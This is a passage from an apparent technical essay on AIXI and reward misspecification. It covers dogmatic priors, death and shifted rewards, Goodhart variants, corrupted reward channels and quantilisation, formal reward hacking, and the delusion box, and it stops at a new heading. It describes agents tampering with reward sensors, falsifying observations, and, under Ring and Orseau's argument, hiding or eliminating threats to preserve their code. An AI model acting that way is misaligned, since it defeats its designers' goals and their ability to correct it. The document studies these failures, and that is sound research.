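If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the hell hypothesis has about 99 per cent of the agent's belief once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose $\xi$ predicts an average reward of 0.3 from idling. Because $\nu$ makes the same prediction, the agent expects 0.3 if it idles. If it repairs something instead, it is about 99 per cent sure that it will never receive any reward again. Even if the remaining one per cent of its belief predicted the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle, its expected average reward from repairing would be less than 0.01. So the agent idles, although repairs would in fact have brought it 0.8.

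While the agent idles, nothing it observes can change the odds it started with, as was the case with the distal and proximal hypotheses. A single repair followed by a reading of 0.8 would refute the hell hypothesis. But the agent expects to lose all future reward if it attempts a repair, whereas it gave up almost none by holding up a sheet of paper.

The theorem requires a computable policy, rewards between 0 and 1, and finite sets of actions and percepts. Later rewards must also count for less, so that their total weight is finite. The agent is sure to stick to the policy only while $\xi$ predicts an average reward above $\varepsilon$ from doing so. If idling came to look almost worthless, the agent would have little to lose and might abandon it. But an adversary can make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, such as the one in Hutter's formula, Leike and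 Hutter prove that *every* policy, computable or not, has some universal prior under which AIXI follows it to the end.

A fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles also allows an "indifference prior". This prior is based on a machine that reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key, scrambles the agent's actions with it, and then runs the rest of the program. Averaged over all keys, every course of action leads to the same percepts with the same probabilities. AIXI therefore has no reason to prefer one action to another, and its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) added a third example, the Gödel prior, which stops AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI, from taking any action.

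### How perverse does the machine have to be?

These proofs show that bad machines exist, but not that a designer who picked an ordinary programming language would end up with one. Leike and Hutter say we should regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. The one behind the indifference prior certainly looks unnatural, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer.

The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, its machine needs only about seven extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. For a predictor, seven bits would mean a handful of extra mistakes at most. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, and "always idle" is a very short policy. A rule that admitted only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine might therefore admit this one. Leike and Hutter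 point out that such a rule would also just move the problem to the choice of reference machine. They describe one serious attempt to define a natural machine, made by Markus Müller in 2010. He looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily each simulates the others, but no such distribution exists.

This also qualifies the claim that AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It has that score only if the measure and the agent use the same universal Turing machine. If the measure uses a different machine, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. With some machines, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

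### What more experience corrects

As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. The idle agent will therefore eventually know very accurately how much reward idling brings, but it may never learn how much repairs would bring.

One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward, because a threat of endless punishment can't deter it. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with such a short horizon succeeds at predicting sequences. With a longer horizon and a dogmatic prior, it might predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Another exception is an agent that looks further and further ahead as time goes on, and whose hypotheses are all simple worlds in which it can recover from any mistake. With experience, its results approach the best possible, whatever its prior. AIXI has no such guarantee, because its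 hypotheses include irreversible disasters.

Designers could make the agent explore more than it calculates is worthwhile. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the optimum whichever universal machine it uses. But it must take actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Some of these predictions will be as groundless as the idle agent's prediction about repairs, but others will be well founded. BayesExp can also approach optimal average performance by falling into a trap, because the best remaining policy is easy to find when there is no way out, even if it earns little reward.

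The agent that repairs and the agent that idles share the goal of maximising the sum of their rewards. If they agreed about what repairs lead to, they would act alike. So the result about dogmatic priors shows that rewards can fail to fix an agent's behaviour because they fail to fix its beliefs. It gives no reason to think that the goal is ambiguous.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

AIXI's goal does have a gap of its own. Some programs print percepts for a while, then fall into an endless loop and never print another. No general method can identify all of these in advance, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.8 to programs that predict some next percept and 0.2 to programs that will print nothing more. Its probabilities for the next percept then add up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the semimeasure loss, where a "semimeasure" is a set of probabilities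 that may add up to less than 1:

$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}P(e\mid h,a)$$

The sum runs over every percept $e$ that might follow history $h$ and action $a$.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this loss as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again. They use a version of AIXI that counts rewards received before a program stops, whereas Hutter's one-line formula counts only programs that last until cycle $m$.

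A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave and that gives it the same reward forever. If that reward is 0, each policy has exactly the same value under both models. AIXI therefore acts as though being dead gave a reward of 0 per cycle, even though nobody specified that reward.

Death counts as a reward of 0, so whether it is a good or a bad outcome depends on the other rewards. No outcome is worse than death if rewards run from 0 to 1, and no outcome is better if they run from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it, provided that some alternative has a value above 0. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

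This is surprising because adding the same number to every reward normally leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. If the designers relabelled their display to run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, the ranking of world states would stay the same, but an agent that had been preserving itself might now try to destroy itself.

### The perilous environment

In their paper extending AIXI to other utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment where the agent has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the environment terminates before giving the reward. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

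An agent that always plays safe gets

$$V_{\text{safe}}=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 1=1$$

An agent that always takes the risk has a probability of $2^{-t}$ of lasting long enough to collect the reward in cycle $t$, so it gets

$$V_{\text{risky}}=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\frac{2}{3}$$

It should play safe. Wyeth and Hutter leave the example there, but shifting the rewards can reverse the preference. If we subtract 3 from both, the safe action gives a reward of −2 and the risky one −1. The same calculation then gives −2 for playing safe and −1/3 for taking the risk.

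Subtracting $c$ from each reward lowers the value of playing safe by $c$, but it lowers the value of the risky policy by only $c/3$, because the risky agent is rarely still running when the later rewards arrive. The agent starts to prefer the risky policy as soon as $c$ passes one half, when both rewards are still positive. By the time $c$ reaches 3, both rewards are negative, so every extra cycle lowers the agent's total and termination is attractive. The agent would then take the risky action even if its reward were −5, since that policy would be worth −5/3, which is still better than the −2 from playing safe.

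Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might exploit this. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself once it became competent enough, which could stop it from improving itself to a dangerous level. They are tentative about the idea, since a suicidal agent could endanger others and it would be hard to give it a safe way to end itself.

The plan also requires the agent to have accurate beliefs about what would kill it. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to a safe world and to one that carries a 10 per cent risk of death in every cycle. If it survives 20 cycles, the odds favour the safe world by about 8 to 1, because the probability of surviving that long in the risky one is only 0.12. This is sound Bayesian reasoning, but the agent can't observe its own death, so its evidence can only ever favour the safe world. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance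 of dying, given the actions it actually takes, falls to zero even if the true risk doesn't.

AIXI may still believe that other actions would be fatal. If it never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence about whether the jump would kill it, so it keeps the belief its prior gave it. With positive rewards, it has good reason never to find out. With negative rewards, it would jump, and if it survived, it would learn that the jump isn't fatal.

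### Death or ignorance?

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has much to do with death. They know of no strong argument that a hypothesis tends to stop predicting when the agent is about to die. A program that falls into a loop may just be a poor predictor. On this reading, the history continues, but the agent doesn't know what comes next.

The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, so the agent's beliefs correspond to a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing it among the continuations. The agent needs a rule for choosing actions given this set. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, the Choquet integral, which here gives each policy its lowest expected value under any distribution in the set.

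If 0 is the lowest possible reward, this changes nothing. The worst continuation pays 0 forever, which is just what death pays. In the perilous environment, though, the lowest possible reward is 1. Each time the agent takes the risky action, there is a one-half chance that it receives 2 and faces the same choice again, and a one-half chance that its prediction runs out. In the second case it assumes a reward of 1 in every later cycle, which is worth 1 in total. The value $C$ of always taking the risk therefore satisfies

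$$C=\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(2+C)+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1$$

so $C = 4/3$. That is more than the 1 it gets from playing safe, and the agent takes the risk before anyone has subtracted anything.

Another option is to follow Solomonoff and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This amounts to ignoring any hypothesis that has stopped predicting, so the risk no longer enters the calculation.

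| Treatment of missing probability | Safe, pays 1 | Risky, pays 2 | Safe, pays −2 | Risky, pays −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The preference depends on the shift only under the death reading. Under the other two readings, subtracting 3 from every possible reward lowers every policy's value by exactly 3. In particular, when rewards run from −1 to 0, an agent that assumes the worst gains nothing from termination, because it expects a reward of −1 at every step afterwards.

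Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and don't claim to have found the right rule. They say that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Part of the worst-case rule's appeal is that, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the values it assigns from below. This generally fails for the death reading once rewards can be negative. That gives a theorist a reason to prefer the worst-case rule, but it has nothing to do with what an agent's designers want.

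The choice between death and ignorance is partly about beliefs, since it concerns what the missing probability stands for. But even if everyone accepts the death reading and agrees on every probability, the agent still needs a number for how good or bad it is to stop, which is a question of values. Martin and colleagues note that designers can supply this number by adding an explicit death state. In the shifted perilous environment, a death reward of −3 per cycle would lower the value of the risky policy to −7/3 and make the agent play safe again. The designers would have to choose the number themselves, because the agent cannot learn what stopping is worth from the rewards it receives while running.

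## What happens when the reward is an imperfect measure of the goal?

Until now the number on the box has always been right, but real designers have to use measures that are only roughly right. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn uses test scores to measure learning. A measure used this way is a proxy for the goal. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

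### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The reward examples here are illustrations.

- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks lucky noise. A robot tries fifty ways of tidying a room and keeps the one with the best reading, which owes some of its lead to flicker in the camera.
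- *Extremal.* The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. A heating system that earns reward for every extra degree makes a cold house comfortable and then unbearable.
- *Causal.* Someone acts on the proxy, or on something that links it to the goal, and breaks the connection. A nursing robot that earns reward for low temperature readings puts the thermometer in iced water.
- *Adversarial.* An agent with different goals exploits the measure. A robot that earns reward for each piece of litter it collects tips out the bins and starts again.

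Regressional and extremal error can arise from selection alone, without tampering. Regressional error is also fairly mild. If the true values and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2, but the highest-scoring option is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest kind of error to correct, since Bayes' rule shows how much to adjust the score. Extremal error is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the reward and the goal can change sharply once the optimiser reaches unfamiliar situations.

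Reward tampering belongs to the other two categories, causal and adversarial failure. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of causal failure "metric manipulation", as when a teacher changes the grades. An agent that puts a sheet of paper in front of the camera is also manipulating the metric. This is adversarial too, because the designers gave the agent an incentive and it responded in a way they didn't want. Manheim and Garrabrant name this pattern after a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

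But adversarial failure doesn't require tampering. The litter robot's counter is accurate, and so was the count of dead cobras. Guarding the reward channel might prevent the trick with the thermometer, but it would do nothing about the bins or the overheated house.

### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, cover sensor faults, software bugs, badly chosen measures and tampering with a single model. An agent moves among a finite set of states. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which reflects what the designers want. The agent receives an observed reward $\hat R(s)$ instead, and a corruption function $C_s$ links the two:

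$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

In an uncorrupted state, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. But suppose a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, $C_s$ turns every reward into 1.

One measure of an agent's performance is its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the whole set-up in advance. Suppose a robot can either stand in the shower, where the reward reading is 1, or bake cakes, where the reading is 0.8. Two possible worlds fit these readings.

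| | Shower | Baking |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in both worlds | 1 | 0.8 |
| True reward in world A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| True reward in world B | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A robot that stays in the shower loses 0.7 per step in world A and nothing in world B, while a robot that bakes loses nothing in A and 0.7 in B. A robot that splits its time evenly between the two loses 0.35 per step in either world. No robot can guarantee a smaller loss. Each true reward in B is 1 minus the one in A, so a robot's true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1 per step, and its losses always add up to 0.7.

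Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof builds a mirror world for each world by replacing every true reward $r$ with $1-r$ and adding a corruption that undoes the change in the agent's readings. As with the box and the camera, the agent gets the same readings in both worlds and can't tell which one it is in. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other.

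They say the result isn't surprising, since a reading tells the agent nothing if any corruption is possible. They therefore add assumptions:

- The designers may know that some states are safe, for example those in which the robot is back in the laboratory.
- At most $q$ of the other states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.
- It can stay in any state it likes.
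- High rewards are common. At most a tenth of the risky states have a true reward below 0.1, at most half have one below 0.5, and so on.

Everitt and colleagues reject the perhaps more natural assumption that reward readings are always close to the true reward, because all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the reading is 1 but the true reward is almost zero.

Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximises its reward readings can do badly. With 100 risky states, of which two may be corrupt, its average regret can reach 0.99 per step. An agent that tries to maximise true reward, and treats readings only as evidence of it, can do just as badly. After visiting every state, it settles on the one whose reading seems most promising, but it cannot check whether that state is corrupt.

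### Choosing at random from the top

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random among the options that score well instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there.

Suppose one of 100 states is corrupt: its reward reading is 1, but its true reward is 0. If no other reading is as high, an agent that maximises the reading goes there and never leaves. An agent that picks at random from the ten states with the highest readings avoids it nine times in ten. If the other nine states each have a true reward of at least 0.9, this agent's expected true reward is at least $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ per step. Even a fully informed agent can't get more than 1 per step, so the expected regret is at most 0.19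 per step.

Everitt and colleagues' general bound on average regret, for $q$ corrupt states out of $|S|$, is

$$1-\Big(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\Big)^2$$

with the threshold set at $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$. With one corrupt state in 100, the threshold is 0.9 and the bound is 0.19, the same as in the example. The assumption that high rewards are common ensures at least ten states to choose from. Their proof also gives the bound at other thresholds.

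| Threshold | States to choose from | Chance of the corrupt state | Expected regret is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 1 in 50 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 1 in 20 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 1 in 5 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 1 | certain | 1 |

A low threshold makes the agent settle for mediocre states, while a high one leaves so few states to choose from that the corrupt state is hard to avoid. The bound is also an average, so even at the best threshold, one agent in ten could remain in the corrupt state permanently.

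Randomness helps because a maximiser heads for the states where the reward reading is inflated. It would gain nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. But the agent must randomise over the right things. Taking random actions keeps returning the agent to the corrupt state if most actions lead there, and sampling from the best-scoring policies fails if most of them collect their reward in the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' more general agent therefore spreads its choice over policies that earn reward in different states. Its guarantee is much weaker in worlds where the agent has to keep travelling to earn reward.

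A test of the idea used a small grid of tiles with one corrupt tile, which had a reading of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, and here it took a random action a tenth of the time. The softmax version varies its actions more but favours those with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward.

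| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's average reading was about 0.92 in every version, so it would have looked successful to anyone who watched only the readings. The quantilisers did far better on true reward, but their results varied a lot from run to run.

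All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles, so a quantiliser should choose evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt one. That would give averages of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 for one, two and four goal tiles. The results for two and four goal tiles are close to this, but two of the three results for one goal tile are far below 0.45, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain why. The grid also has too few good tiles to satisfy the assumption behind their bound, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't test the bound.

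### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

An ordinary reinforcement learner gets a reading for the shower only while it is in the shower, where its sensor fails, so it has no other reading to check that one against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be in the shower.

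In a simple example, there are two states, and at most one is corrupt. In each state, the agent receives a report that the first state is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. The agent can safely believe this report, because it could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary learner would observe only the value of its current state, 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, so three possibilities for the true values would remain.

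An agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. If up to three states are corrupt, reports from seven different states are enough, because at least four of them must be right and those four will agree. Once an agent that aims at true reward has learned the function, its average regret falls to zero.

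This works for faults in the agent's own senses, which depend on where the agent is. It doesn't help if the person in the kitchen is mistaken about showers and gives the same wrong answer everywhere. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about human life, or careful human evaluations made in the laboratory, could often meet the condition. They are less confident about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from a person's actions, because those actions mostly give information about nearby states.

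### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Designers might hope to avoid all this with a proxy that is crude but harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

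where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, a rise in the proxy can never come with a fall in the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0), but is worth less to the owner (1 versus 2). If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, this kind of reversal can't happen as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random, so the proxy is safe.

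The proxy reward stops being safe once the robot can randomise. If the robot cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, its proxy reward and true reward are both 0.5. If it cleans only the kitchen, its proxy reward is 0 but its true reward is 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair of reward functions is unhackable over the set of all randomised policies only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

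When policies may depend on the whole history, an unhackable pair in which neither function is constant must rank all policies alike. In such a pair, some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both. An agent that flips a weighted coin once to choose between these two policies can achieve any score in between. For any third policy, some weighting $\alpha$ of the coin matches its proxy score and some weighting $\beta$ matches its true score. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would beat the third policy by one measure and lose to it by the other, which would make the pair hackable. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal for every policy, and both measures rank policies by this shared weighting.

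For a finite set of policies, in contrast, a harmless proxy that differs from the true reward nearly always exists. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if some policy scores badly on the proxy but would do enormous good. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. An agent trained on a hackable proxy could therefore go wrong, but may never do so.

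A guarantee can be limited to the policies that matter most. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of unhackability to two policies, the one that maximises a repaired proxy and a trusted reference policy. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable for these two policies, and the first policy scores higher than the reference by the proxy, it can't score lower by the true reward. This is much weaker than a guarantee over all policies, but it may be enough for someone deciding whether to replace a system that already works.

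### How often, and how badly

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. They generated many small worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states, and gave each a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

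Optimising a proxy reward can raise the true reward at first and then lower it, and the reason is geometric. A policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat sides. The true reward rises steadily in one direction through this solid, and the proxy rises in another. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, an optimiser that starts in the interior and follows the proxy at first improves both. When it reaches a side, it has to move along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

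If designers know that the angle is at most $\theta$, they can therefore stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times its steepest possible rate. For an angle of 30 degrees, that is half the steepest rate. This rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the kind of world. The guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than $\theta$.

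The harm an imperfect reward can do depends partly on how common extreme errors are. Developers who train language models on human ratings usually have the model maximise a learned reward, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty uses KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

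For instance, suppose the original model produces an error above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. An error above a million then occurs once in a trillion outputs, and errors of that size average two million. If a new model produces them once in 100,000 outputs instead, its average reward rises by about 20. The KL divergence for this change is roughly $\alpha\ln(\alpha/q)$, where $q$ is the old probability and $\alpha$ the new one, which comes to about 0.00016. If the chance of an error above $x$ were $e^{-x}$, the KL divergence for the same change would be about 10.

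If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can therefore earn arbitrarily high reward while behaving almost exactly like the original and being no more useful. If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty keeps increasing true utility. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They warn that error and utility are probably not independent in practice, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

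*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without a penalty. Normally distributed error has only a weak effect. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scorers, higher scores go with *lower* true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a formal account that doesn't assume independence.

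### What the measure leaves out

A proxy can also fail without noise, because it omits things that matter. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming as of 2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examines a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In this model, the world has several valuable features, resources are limited, and the proxy includes only some of the features. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on it could go to a feature the proxy includes.

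Suppose true utility is $x+y$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty, and resources allow any combination with $2^x+2^y\le20$ and neither below zero. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty. Total utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

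Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a technical condition, compactness, under which maximising the proxy eventually does arbitrarily large harm. Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the example where the proxy measures happiness but omits beauty, yet maximising happiness there can still leave the world better off than before. Beauty can't fall below zero, and their theorem implies harm only if an omitted feature can fall far enough. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest value, although a proxy can clearly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

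Neth's replacement condition, "actual balance", requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were. The condition is close to assuming the conclusion, but designers can ask whether it holds for any feature they have left out. It also applies to utilities with a lower limit. This matters because the rewards in most theorems about AIXI lie between 0 and 1.

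Neth is pessimistic about remedies. Designers could keep replacing the proxy, but the known method requires them to measure every feature, and they use proxies because they can't do that. They could stop the system as soon as things get worse, but only if they notice in time and can switch it off.

### If the optimiser is AIXI

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. AIXI limits neither, since it considers every policy, including those that cover the lens. The exception for finite sets of policies offers little help in practice, even if it applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime and finite sets of actions and percepts. Such an agent has finitely many deterministic policies, but the number is astronomical, and a harmless proxy would have to avoid contradicting the true reward on any pair of them, including policies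 that involve tampering.

A perfect maximiser follows only the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, so how the proxy ranks most pairs of policies doesn't matter. But one misjudged policy is enough to cause harm if it ranks first.

Bounded rewards prevent the heavy-tailed failure in AIXI, because no single reading can be enormous. But the corrupt tile in the grid needed a reading of only 1 to outrank the accurate tiles, which read 0.9. Bayes' rule can correct regressional error, but not for AIXI, which uses the rule to predict readings. A random camera error that raises a reading adds to AIXI's total just as a real improvement would.

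AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, so early stopping or quantilisation would change its formula. A quantilising AIXI would also be hard to define, because Everitt and colleagues' agent visits every state before it chooses, whereas AIXI never has the same history twice and may be in a world with fatal traps. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when states are hidden or infinite in number, or when the agent's actions can influence the corruption, and AIXI may face all of these conditions.

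Decoupled feedback helps only an agent that aims to maximize the true reward. If someone in the kitchen tells AIXI that the shower reading is false, AIXI may well believe them, but it will still prefer the shower if it expects higher readings there.

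## Does giving the agent a utility function instead of a reward solve the problem?

AIXI prefers the shower because its utility function adds up reward readings. Designers could keep AIXI's way of learning and planning but replace that sum with a rule of their own. If the rule scores what the agent sees, the agent still has a reason to falsify what it sees. Scoring the state of the world instead largely removes that reason, but the designers must then identify the right part of a world model that the agent hasn't learned yet.

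### The delusion box

Hutter raised the problem of reward hacking in his 2005 book on AIXI. He guessed that AIXI would leave its own reward system alone, because he assumed that hacking it would reduce AIXI's reward in the long run. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a device that lets an agent hack its reward without this loss.

Ring and Orseau's delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the world and a small program for the box. The world's response passes through this program before it reaches the agent. The program changes nothing at first, but the agent can replace it to show itself anything it likes. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists. They compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different objectives.

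The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, so it programs the box to return a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau are deliberately cautious in assuming that, if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and ordinary behaviour earns the maximum. Even so, an agent that would otherwise average a reward of $\bar r$ will use the box once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. For an average reward of 0.6, this threshold is about 71 per cent.

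The goal-seeking agent gets a score of 1 when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the score's value. Only its observations determine whether it has succeeded. Suppose the goal is to see three views from a mountain top. The climb takes ten steps, but the box can supply the views in three steps. The agent uses the box if $2^{-3}$ times the probability that the box exists is greater than $2^{-10}$, which means the probability must be above 1 in 128.

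The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated, so the agent programs the box to send something simple, such as an endless row of zeros, and stops making mistakes.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant step. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that still fit the history $h$. The agent might learn about the world behind the box from a real observation, but not from a sequence it programmed itself, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it won't use the box consistently.

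Ring and Orseau present all four conclusions as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. They support the claims about reward and goals with short inequalities, and the claim about the prediction seeker with an approximate count of the errors a universal predictor makes. Their claim about the knowledge seeker concerns an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

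The reward seeker can use the box to falsify its reward and still see everything else, whereas the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to stop seeing the real environment. This difference matters in Ring and Orseau's second model, where the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. Once its box works, a reward seeker has nothing left to gain except security. They argue that, in a simplified case where the only possible replacement is a program that always gives itself 0, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. A goal seeker might hide, eliminate threats or negotiate to make itself safe before switching on the box.

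They suggest that a knowledge seeker may therefore be the best basis for a general AI. It pursues what its designers specified, but because it only wants to learn about the world, it need not care whether the world is going well.

### Six places to tamper

The delusion box combines several kinds of interference that are worth separating. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) start from AIXI and move its parts into the environment, where the agent's actions can reach them. They find six possible targets for interference. The camera examples here are illustrations.

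| What the agent changes | With the box and the camera | When this could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Writes a 1 over the stored reading | Whatever the reward depends on |
| Reward function | Edits the software so that every image counts as a 1 | Whatever the reward depends on |
| Observation signal | Feeds the software an old picture of a 1 | If the reward depends on observations |
| Observation function | Alters the camera so that every scene looks like a 1 | If the reward depends on observations |
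| Belief | Edits its stored estimate of the number on the box | If the reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief update | Changes how it interprets evidence, so that everything suggests a 1 | If the reward depends on beliefs |

Majha and colleagues simulated the first four on square grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide, using a computable approximation of AIXI. An ordinary dispenser gave rewards, and stepping on a blue tile made one of the four changes. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed this opportunity, but agents that could plan far enough ahead took it consistently. The agents knew the map from the start, except for the dispenser's location, so the simulations are weak evidence about how an agent would discover such a shortcut. Majha and colleagues didn't simulate tampering with beliefs, and they say it is unclear whether an agent that follows Bayes' rule would have any reason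 to do it.

### Scoring the whole history

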